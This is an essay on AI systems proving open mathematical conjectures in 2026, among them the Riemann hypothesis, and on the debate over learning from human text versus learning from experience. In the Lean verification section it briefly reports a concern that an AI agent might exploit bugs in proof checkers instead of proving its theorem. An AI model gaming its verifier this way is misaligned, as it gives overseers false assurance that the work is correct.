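Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph, a standard measure of how strongly it is connected, and μ is the largest number of edges that share no endpoints. The network found a counterexample with 19 points. We can check by hand that 19 points are enough, using a graph with two hubs, each joined to 8 points of its own and both joined to one shared point. Every edge touches a hub, so μ is 2. The largest eigenvalue is √10, or about 3.16. The left side is therefore about 5.16, which is less than the right side, √18 + 1, or about 5.24.

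Wagner's method works well when the score improves gradually on the way to a solution. A search has much less to guide it on the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, which is about 60 years old. The conjecture concerns lists of words in letters such as *x* and *y* and their inverses, with as many words as letters. Setting all the words equal to the identity defines a group. If that group contains only the identity, then according to the conjecture, three kinds of simple move are always enough to reduce the list to the single letters. The moves are inverting a word, multiplying it by another word in the list, and putting a letter in front of it and the letter's inverse behind it. For example, the list *xy*, *y* becomes *x*, *y* if we multiply the first word by the inverse of the second.

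Other lists are far harder because the words may have to grow very long before they shrink. Caltech reports that solutions to such problems can take a million steps or more, and that a solver may not know whether a path is right until the end. Ali Shehper, Sergei Gukov and colleagues therefore trained their system on easy lists first and then on harder ones. It learned to combine long sequences of steps into "super moves". The work needed only small computers.

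The project solved families of lists that had been possible counterexamples for about 25 years, but it did not settle the conjecture. Caltech credits the AI system with solving these families. Ju and Dong report more specifically that ordinary search algorithms solved the infinite families, and that the trained agent then solved two more lists those algorithms had missed.

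## The record on open mathematical problems

Programs like Wagner's search for one kind of object at a time. The best-known open problems solved in 2026 were solved by general language models, which mostly wrote proofs. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the mathematician Christina Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count the famous ones solved each year since 2015. Until 2025 the count was about three a year, with no stated use of AI. In 2026 it was 13, all solved with AI, including three that Wikipedia did not yet list.

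### From contests to unpublished lemmas

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems. Feng and colleagues also tested it on 30 problems of Olympiad difficulty, where it scored 65.7%. By early 2026 their research agent Aletheia, which runs on a later version of the model, scored 95.1%. Aletheia did less well on PhD-level exercises. It answered fewer than 60% of them, and more than 82% of those answers were right.

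Aletheia's most independent research result is a general formula for eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry. The mathematicians who needed these constants had worked out only some examples. Aletheia found the formula without human intervention, using methods from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to those mathematicians. People wrote the final paper because they believe an author must be able to answer for its contents. A model trained on many fields of mathematics has an advantage when a problem in one field needs methods from another.

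A model that has read widely can also produce results that look more original than they are. Aletheia worked through 700 Erdős problems listed as open and resolved four by itself, most of them with elementary arguments. Another problem, nominally open since 1980, turned out to be nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. Feng and colleagues left it out of their count and do not call any of Aletheia's results a major advance.

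In early 2026, 11 mathematicians organized First Proof, a test that avoided this difficulty by using ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers. AI developers had a week to prove them. The journalist Joseph Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that an OpenAI model proved about five and Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs. Between them, the systems at least partly solved up to eight. The best public models had proved two, and outsiders who linked several models proved one more.

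Google's team said no person had intervened. OpenAI said its staff provided limited supervision. They sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked for clearer proofs after experts had commented, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems. The models also produced a lot of wrong mathematics. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that the models overstate known results when they cite them and that their long calculations contain hidden mistakes.

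### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 open problems. The company says almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Most of the figures below come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which compiled them four days later.

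| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Special cases solved | 27% |
| Complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Counterexamples | 21% |
| Proofs withdrawn by October 10 | 3 |
| Proofs repaired by October 10 | 14 |
| Average computation per result | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro |

This release is more informative than a list of successes because it includes the number of attempts. The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of three hours per published result. If the failed attempts took as long, the total was closer to 32 hours per published result. That is still very little for a problem that specialists had failed to solve, and far less than OpenAI had used a month earlier, when it ran 10,000 agents on the fluid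 equations.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted on November 20, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a formal proof in Lean, while several results without one had failed. According to Torres, however, many of the October results had not undergone Kevin Buzzard's full set of tests for Lean proofs as of mid-November.

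Some of the new results also depend on one another. One concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation, such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They had hoped to extend that result to fractions by using a particular kind of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody found one. The model's 62-page proof does not need such a definition. It relies instead on two other theorems from the same release, and an error in either would invalidate it. Nobody had confirmed those theorems when Leech and colleagues wrote.

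### The Unique Games Conjecture

The October release also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed. A unique game has variables that can each take *k* values, and constraints on pairs of variables in which the value of either one determines the other. For example, *y* might have to equal *x* + 3, counting around a circle of *k* numbers. If all the constraints can be satisfied at once, it is easy to find a solution by choosing a value for one variable, using the constraints to work out the others, and trying a different value if they conflict.

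The conjecture is that for any small ε, there is a *k* for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can hold from games where no more than a fraction ε can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is also NP-hard to find a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives.

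The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by her husband, includes her first reactions to OpenAI's proof. Proofs in this area usually encode each value as a long string of bits, so that checking a few random bits can expose a false claim. The usual choice, the long code, uses 2<sup>*k*</sup> bits to encode one of *k* values. Moshkovitz wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike either the long code or its shorter relative. She still suspects that a more natural code would work.

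She was much harsher about the proof's use of earlier work. The paper cites many results without explaining why they apply, even where known impossibility theorems seem to rule them out, and she found many of the citations irrelevant. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra to assemble the basic guarantees of one component from statements scattered through the text. These are one expert's text messages from the night of the release and may not be her settled view, but they suggest that a model trained on human papers can invent a construction that a specialist does not recognize, and explain it badly.

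Few people could follow the paper, so readers relied mostly on the accompanying Lean proof to judge the result. Such a proof can establish the theorem without confirming the written argument. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier result about the fluid equations does not correspond to the written proof.

### Two theorems about computation

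On October 26, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies them all. With *n* variables, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible assignments. The hypothesis is that every algorithm needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero.

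OpenAI's algorithm needs only $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. This can still be far more than any fixed power of *n*, so P versus NP remains open. But many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis, which is now refuted. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and people posted simpler arguments within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's paper on the problem reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16, without human input. OpenAI had not yet published its proof, so Claude could not have copied it.

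Similarly, on November 23, both companies proved Leslie Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture. It compares two ways of combining the entries of a square matrix, the determinant and the permanent. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computing the determinant takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows as a fixed power of the matrix's size. Valiant conjectured that no method of computing the permanent has this property.

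Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* matrix takes at least $e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ operations for some constant *c*, and that OpenAI proved a bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of *n*, but far more slowly than the roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> operations that the best known method uses. The different exponents suggest separate proofs, so the ability to prove such theorems does not seem unique to one company's training recipe.

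### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its zeros have real part 1/2, except for a well-understood set called the trivial zeros. The further to the right a zero lies, the more irregular the primes can be. In August, Claude was asked to prove the hypothesis and could not, but it produced a different result about the zeros. Anthropic presents that result as an extension of earlier mathematicians' ideas. The October release included a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

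That theorem limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* to about *x*<sup>7/8</sup>. The full Riemann hypothesis implies a limit of about the square root of *x*. For *x* = 10<sup>16</sup>, ignoring smaller factors, the two limits are 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>8</sup>. The number theorist Frank Calegari, in a digest that Leech and colleagues quote, called the October theorem a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Opinions of its originality were less favorable. The proof contains a new sieve, a tool for isolating primes, but OpenAI's paper describes the main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

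Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis. They also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that this does not cover the wider families of functions that mathematicians often include in the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis".

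#### The route of the proof

The starting point is a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a version of the problem about curves over finite number systems. To show that a set of points is small, we construct a polynomial of degree *d* that is not zero everywhere but vanishes *m* times over at each point. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so there are at most *d*/*m* points. With degree 1,000 and multiplicity 20, there are at most 50. Multiplicity strengthens the bound, but it has no obvious meaning for whole numbers.

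Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a known construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links.

The chains yield estimates for sums over primes similar to this one:

$$G(y)=\sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n}-1\right)-y\log y+(1+\gamma)\,y$$

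Here Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, *G*(*y*) stays within about 0.046√*y* of log 2π, or 1.838, apart from a small correction. At *y* = 10, for example, *G* is 1.861. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument, which we can reduce to three steps:

1. Theta lifts, together with tools from the theory of Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, show that certain combinations of these sums never rise much above √*x* on ranges from *Y* to *Y*<sup>3/2</sup>, with *Y* as large as we like.
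2. A zero with real part above 1/2 would make the sums break that bound somewhere in such a range. There is therefore no such zero.
3. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry that pairs every zero to the right of the line with one to the left. With none on the right, all of them lie on the line.

Only the first step is hard. The other two transform its estimate by well-understood methods, and most of the first step's ingredients are also known. Torres reports that Terence Tao, on a first look, found that the proof draws on much of the Langlands program, a large body of theory connecting number theory with symmetry. Claude's use of the chain of lifts seems to be the main new idea. That judgment comes largely from Alpöge, because nobody could yet explain the whole proof when Maier wrote.

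#### What people contributed

By his own account, Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude toward the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then went further than he could follow in areas outside his expertise. According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine contrasts his months of guidance with the single prompts that produced most of OpenAI's October results. Nobody has published a test of whether Claude could have found the proof without him.

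The mathematician Brian Conrad called Alpöge's release of a proof he did not fully understand "frankly completely outrageous". Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). He compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof and takes it off the shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it. He later accepted a reader's criticism that this comparison made Alpöge sound too passive, and wrote that he did not know how to judge the achievement.

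People have begun to read the book. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide that the number theorist Michael Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates, and proves the two estimates from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to 13 further statements but does not prove them, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for those statements.

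#### What Lean contributed

Without Lean, mathematicians could not practically have accepted this proof so soon. The code filled 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled it and that two independent tools matched its conclusion to Mathlib's statement. Several independently written programs then checked the logic. According to Rubinstein, one of them, nanoda, checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend and found no errors.

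So many programs were used because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving its theorem, though he had not seen one do so unasked. He wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof of its reliability, and it accepted the Riemann proof too.

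The proportions of the original code are a poor measure of how much of the proof's mathematics was old, because the code contained so much padding. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, the final argument needs only 6.6% of the 17.4 million lines. The rest builds tools, many of them established theory that Mathlib lacked. That 6.6% is still over a million lines, but on November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the entire proof in about 76,000. Alpöge called the original code full of garbage, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026). He also said that his widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages for a written version had been a joke.

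### Elliptic curves and a method from 2006

Progress has been narrower on the ranks of elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, which has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The tangent line at that point meets the curve again at *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000, another solution in fractions. Drawing more lines through known solutions produces infinitely many. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others this way, apart from a finite set. This curve has rank 1.

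Curves of high rank are very rare. In 2006 the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered a technique that starts with a family of curves constructed to have many independent solutions. A computer then searches the family for curves with even more. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches with this technique raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

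The AI systems improved a search within a human method, much as AlphaEvolve did with the laser method for matrix multiplication. OpenAI's proofs later went beyond the laser method, but nothing similar has happened with ranks. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding higher ranks cannot prove that they do.

### Undisclosed training

These results show that systems trained on human text can do research mathematics at the highest level, but they provide much less evidence about which part of the training made that possible. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed how it trained its model, though OpenAI published ten summaries of its model's reasoning in October.

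Indirect evidence supports both parts. Stepanov's method and theta lifts came from the literature, so the Riemann proof could hardly have taken its present form without human text. But developers can all train on the same published mathematics, so text alone does not explain why company models proved five or six of the First Proof lemmas when public models proved two. Howlett suggests that the companies may have used better unreleased models, more elaborate arrangements of several models, or undisclosed human help. If the unreleased models were better, more reinforcement learning or a larger network could be the reason.

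No system trained from scratch has a comparable result. The closest are the multiplication schemes and graph counterexamples that programs found by search. Such a program could in principle have attempted some of the 78 counterexamples in OpenAI's October release, but the other 294 results are mostly general theorems. Even AlphaProof, which learned from human proofs, did much worse by itself on Erdős problems than a general language model with access to Lean.

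## The arguments over which route will lead

The results of 2026 cannot show how far each route will go, so people who expect one of them to win rely on both the history of AI and general claims about data. The best-known argument for learning from experience comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

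### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first. The program then stops improving, and a method that uses much more computation overtakes it. In the 1970s, for example, speech recognition programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation.

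Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of computation can improve a program only by adding human knowledge. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the added knowledge often makes the program less able to use it. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

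AlphaZero fits this account well, since it combines search with learning and has almost no built-in knowledge of chess. Whether language models fit is less clear. Sutton objects to knowledge that researchers write into a program, but a language model learns number theory from data, as the successful speech systems learned from large training sets. But he also wants agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a language model contains a great deal of what people have discovered. *The Bitter Lesson* leaves open whether human text is a resource for learning or another form of built-in knowledge.

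### Is human text running out?

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI is moving from an era of human data to one in which agents learn mostly from data they generate by acting. Their reasons are that human data is running out, that a system that imitates people cannot go far beyond them, and that experience has neither limit.

On the first point, they write that most of the data that could improve a strong system has already been used or soon will be, and that progress from imitation alone is slowing. Another million pages of school algebra would teach today's best models almost nothing, so the supply of useful data can shrink while the total amount of text grows. The claim about data is hard to check because which data is useful depends on the model.

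Some developers already rely heavily on machine-written text, which made up nearly half of the pretraining data for most of the K2-Horizon models. This is weak evidence of a shortage. Developers may also choose machine-written text because it contains more worked reasoning than ordinary web pages.

Even a severe shortage of text would have limited consequences, because text can be reused in training. AlphaProof's network went over the same text many times. A shortage would slow the growth of pretraining and make reinforcement learning more valuable by comparison. That would give developers a reason to add experience to what a model has learned from people, but not to start again from random weights.

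### Can an imitator go beyond its sources?

Silver and Sutton base their second premise partly on the fact that no existing text contains undiscovered theorems. They also argue that imitation passes on mistakes. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem as the work of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world. Human graders impose a similar limit, because they cannot reward a strategy if they don't see its value.

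An imitator can do better than each of the people it imitates. Suppose 15 experts each answer a type of question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 95% of the time, so a model that learns to give the most common answer will beat each of them. This works only for errors that the experts do not share. A program trained on expert backgammon from 1990 would have learned to slot its opening rolls, an error that nearly all the experts made.

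Shared errors are less of a problem in mathematics than in physics, because old mathematics is mostly incomplete rather than false. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, is still correct. Mathematicians do pass on expectations that may be wrong, but text-trained systems have overturned some of these, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the belief that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2.

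These results do not contradict Silver and Sutton, because their claim is about imitation "in isolation" and the leading models also go through reinforcement learning. FunSearch is a better test of the claim, because it found its record cap sets without changing its language model's weights. A model trained on human text can therefore contribute to a discovery without learning from its own results, as long as something else checks and selects what it produces.

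Sutton now makes roughly the same distinction. The Decoder reports a 2026 speech in which he said that feedback from a clear goal, such as a checkmate or a formally valid proof, turns generation into discovery. He listed systems already "capable of true creativity and true discovery", among them AlphaZero, AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. AlphaProof and Claude Code both depend on models that learned from human text, so Sutton evidently thinks that systems that start from human work can still make discoveries.

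Sutton is more critical of what language models learn from text alone. In a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a model has to learn how the world works to predict trillions of words about it. Sutton replied that mimicking what people say is not building a model of the world. This objection has more force in physics than in mathematics, because text can only describe an experiment but can contain an entire proof. A model that can reliably continue proofs has therefore learned some mathematics.

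### Is experience unlimited?

The third premise is that experience improves as the learner does. Silver and Sutton argue that a strong agent will quickly outgrow any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data, while its own attempts stay near the limit of its ability. Their main mathematical example is AlphaProof, which they say trained on about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million of its own. The later paper on AlphaProof counts proof steps instead and gives a ratio of 200 to one.

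They expect that experience will eventually "dwarf" human data in general systems too. It did not in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, one of the few large models with published figures. If each of its 5.3 million attempts used 10,000 tokens, the total would be 53 billion, less than 0.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain its base model. The proportion may be much higher in the unreleased models of 2026.

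Silver and Sutton's proposal extends beyond practice with a proof checker to agents that learn continuously for years, act through instruments as well as text, and find ways of reasoning that do not copy human thought. Rewards would come from measured consequences, such as a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a new material. A person could also supply a reward by eating a cake and reporting that it tastes good, but an expert's judgment of the recipe beforehand would not be a measured consequence. A second network could keep the agent useful by choosing which measurements count toward a user's goal and adjusting that choice according to the user's satisfaction.

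Lean's check already gives mathematics a reward of this kind, but nothing comparable measures whether a theorem was worth proving. Experience is unlimited, but learning from it can make a system worse, as it did with the conjecturers that drifted into long "A or B" statements. KataGo played an enormous number of games without learning to handle the ring. AlphaGeometry is evidence against the claim about synthetic data, since it reached Olympiad level by training on a fixed collection of generated theorems, though only in geometry.

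Outside mathematics and games, experience also costs money. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) describes a panel at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, an annual meeting of young researchers and prizewinners. The physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said a learning system could in principle control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, but a mistake would send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. The physicist Kyle Cranmer said reinforcement learning works best when experiments are fast and essentially free. Silver, who was also on the panel, agreed that it should be used where a system can learn from small mistakes. A failed proof attempt in Lean uses only computation, so this objection applies much more to the wider plan for science than to mathematics.

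### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver also has a reason for starting from scratch that would hold even if learning from human mathematics produced results sooner. He told his Heidelberg audience that giving a system human knowledge leaves open the deepest question for AI, how a system can learn for itself.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. It was the largest seed round, or first major investment, that any European company had received. Investors include Google and the chipmaker Nvidia. The state-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million, and the UK government's Sovereign AI Fund added an undisclosed amount. The UK government's *UK backs company building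 breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* describes systems that interact with their environment, test ideas and improve over time.

*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* gives the fullest public description of the method. Huang and Lin wrote it for Sequoia, the venture capital firm that co-led the investment and so has an interest in the company's success. The paper describes a "superlearner" that will use no pretraining, human data or imitation. The system would learn everything from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it", and might rediscover language, science and mathematics before going beyond them.

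Huang and Lin cite AlphaGo Zero in support of the plan. They say AlphaGo's Elo rating rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000 when DeepMind stopped training it on human games. This overstates the effect of removing those games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. AlphaGo Master had the same type of network but started from human games, and the result of its match against AlphaGo Zero implies a gap of only about 360 points.

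People also have to design the "world built to teach it", deciding what the agent can do there, what it can observe and what counts as success. An agent trained without text or worked examples still depends on these human choices, and the Minecraft experiments showed that well-chosen controls and rewards can replace much of what human recordings would otherwise provide.

Ineffable has hired experienced people to attempt this. In September, Kahn reported that six "cofounders" had joined, including Junhyuk Oh, who worked on AlphaStar, and Wojciech Czarnecki, who developed the spinning-top account of games. The company had apparently announced no research results by early December, so the investment reflects confidence in Silver's record but isn't evidence about the method.

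Sutton has founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with another former student, Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the company aims to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The company's long-term target is a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a dim light bulb.

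Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and has to keep correcting its approximation. Data from a simulator reflects the simulator's simplifications, and generating more data does not remove them. If this is right, it is also a problem for a system that learns in a specially built world, so the two main advocates of learning from experience may disagree about where the experience should come from.

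The hypothesis applies less clearly to mathematics. A computer can simulate a game of Go or check a proof in Lean exactly, so synthetic proofs do not distort the rules. They can still cover a poor selection of theorems, but synthetic data clearly helped AlphaGeometry and AlphaTensor.

### What the literature supplies

An essay in Boston Review disputes the popular argument that AI will master mathematics because mathematics, like Go, is a game, and AlphaZero mastered Go after people said AI never could. Even if mathematics were a game, the conclusion would not follow, because the argument does not show that what is true of one game is true of all games.

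The prediction that AI will master mathematics is older than AlphaZero. In the late 1950s, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon expected computers to match people in mathematics, music, chess and psychotherapy within a decade. Computers did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. In 2019 Christian Szegedy, who worked on the HOL Light experiments with and without human proofs, predicted a superhuman mathematician by 2029. If that means a system that can prove theorems specialists had failed to prove for decades, the prediction came true three years early, with a system that learned from human text. Nobody has shown a system that also decides what mathematics should study, which a stricter definition might require.

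The essay argues more broadly that mathematicians want understanding as well as true statements. It cites Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof is one "that makes us wiser", and points out that proof checkers alone do not make us wiser. Human writing gives a system the names, comparisons and explanations that people use to understand one another. AlphaZero had none of these, so grandmasters had to learn its chess concepts from examples. But training on human text does not guarantee clarity, since nobody could explain the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared.

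The mathematical literature also supplies concepts and goals. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis used theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, and a system that began with axioms would have had to invent these or find substitutes. It would also have needed a reason to study the zeros of the zeta function, and no verifier scores whether a question is worth studying. The best substitute so far is to score a theorem by its usefulness in later proofs, but that score depends on the mathematics the system is already doing.

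#### An AI in Babylon

In *All the math we will not see* (2026), the mathematician Della Corte asks us to imagine Babylon in 600 BC with today's computers and learning methods, but with only Babylonian and Egyptian mathematics to train on. He doubts that anyone would expect such an AI to produce Archimedes' results on floating paraboloids. He then asks whether an AI in London in 1550 would have arrived at forcing, a modern technique for showing that the usual axioms cannot settle a question. He thinks we are cautious about these cases because we know how much mathematics was still to be developed, and that we are more confident about today's AI only because we do not know what comes next.

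He divides mathematical work into three ingredients: existing mathematics, stimuli from the outside world, and the internal labor of whoever does it. A mathematician knows a tiny fraction of existing mathematics but is constantly exposed to the world. Mapmaking, for example, contributed to differential geometry, and the study of heat led to Fourier analysis. A language model has far more existing mathematics to draw on than any person, but almost no stimuli from the outside world.

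By this division, a prover that starts from axioms is worse off than the AI in Babylon, because it has only the third ingredient. But the argument does not entirely favor learning from literature, because language models mostly lack the second ingredient, which the agents that Silver and Sutton describe would get from their sensors and experiments. Della Corte's reasoning therefore counts much more against self-play inside a proof checker than against learning from experience in general.

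One reply to the thought experiment is that the same doubt applies to any single human. No Babylonian would have discovered forcing either. That discovery took many generations of people who wrote down their results, taught one another and argued. A fair comparison would give the AI a large population of agents, a shared library and the equivalent of many centuries. The reply weakens the claim that AI in particular cannot get beyond its starting point, but it implies that progress depends on an accumulated literature, whether people or machines write it.

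Researchers could run the thought experiment by training a model only on text from before a certain date and testing whether it could reach later discoveries. They would have to keep out modern introductions, footnotes and corrected editions, any of which could reveal those discoveries. A failure would also be hard to interpret. Current language models learn from trillions of tokens, and far less text survives from earlier centuries, so the model might fail because it had too little training data.

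Open problems provide a smaller test of the same kind, since the solution cannot be in the training text. Models trained on text up to 2026 have solved many of them. But people had already posed these problems, whereas forcing was a new way of doing mathematics. Della Corte expects AI to keep producing technically difficult results, so even the Riemann proof, released two months after his essay, does not contradict him. If an AI produced a new theory and mathematicians chose to develop it, that would be stronger evidence against his doubts. No result could refute his further claim that such mathematics would still be the AI's own and no substitute for what people would have created.

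He worries most that mathematics will become more uniform if everyone uses the same tools. Dominique Manchon, in a comment on the essay, adds that the mathematics available for training now includes any poor work AI has already produced. Systems trained from scratch might avoid both problems. Separate runs could settle on different concepts, as the traffic agents settled on different sides of the road. People would then have to learn several unfamiliar kinds of mathematics, however.

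### Human text as scaffolding

Many of the systems in this dispute combine the two routes, starting with human text and then using reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton allow for this, noting that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but people are part of that experience. They also say that a small amount of human data may enable a large amount of independent learning.

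Combining the two routes may have a drawback. If the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found after reinforcement learning also occurs in much larger models, starting from human mathematics would speed up the early stages of learning but might limit the later ones. The 2026 results make a low limit implausible, but they cannot rule out a higher one.

People still disagree about whether the need to start from human data is temporary. People debating AlphaProof online have compared this start to scaffolding, because developers use imitation to get reinforcement learning working and can usually discard it afterward. DeepMind did so with AlphaGo Zero, and DreamerV3 managed without human video in Minecraft. By this reasoning, an "AlphaProof Zero" should follow, and one participant suggested, perhaps not seriously, that it would take a year to get a perfect Olympiad score.

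The pattern of systems discarding human examples has exceptions. DreamerV3 learned to play Minecraft without them, but it had simplified controls, and its successor went back to human recordings. AlphaStar was far weaker when trained without human games. Imitation seems easiest to discard in domains like Go, where random behavior already earns some reward, whereas random proof steps almost never earn any.

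Skeptics in the debate have said they would change their minds if a system reached Olympiad level without training on human text or on machine-written material that uses human mathematical ideas. The system could start with the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) and choose its own sequence of problems. It could also generate its own theorems, as AlphaGeometry did, if its deduction engine contained very little human mathematics. One skeptic would be almost as surprised by a system that reached that level after training on human text with the mathematics removed. AlphaProof does not come close to meeting these conditions, and no published system has met them.

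They were less sure about a smaller test, a proof of Cantor's theorem from the same axioms. The theorem says that no function *f* can match the members of a set *S* with all the subsets of *S*. The proof needs one idea, which is to consider the set

$$D = \{x \in S : x \notin f(x)\}$$

Cantor's theorem says that no function *f* can match the members of a set with all of its subsets. The proof defines *D* as the set of members that don't belong to the subset *f* matches them with. If *f* matched some member *d* with *D*, then *d* would belong to *D* exactly when it did not, which is impossible. A prover would first need to express functions and subsets using only the relation "is a member of", but the condition defining *D* is then so short that a search through simple formulas might find it. Finding this proof would therefore be weak evidence that a system can invent concepts. Skeptics expect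 inventing concepts to be the hard part, because mathematicians repeatedly create concepts and then study them. A system that reinvented most of the definitions in use today would be much stronger evidence against the skeptics' view.

The scaffolding view is harder to refute than the skeptics' view, which a single success would disprove. The absence of an AlphaProof Zero may only mean that no laboratory has seriously tried to build one. Evidence against the scaffolding view would require a large, well-designed attempt that stopped improving below Olympiad level while a similar system with human data kept improving. Ineffable has the money for such an attempt, and its stated method rules out human data. To satisfy the skeptics, it would also have to keep human theorems and definitions out of the world it builds.
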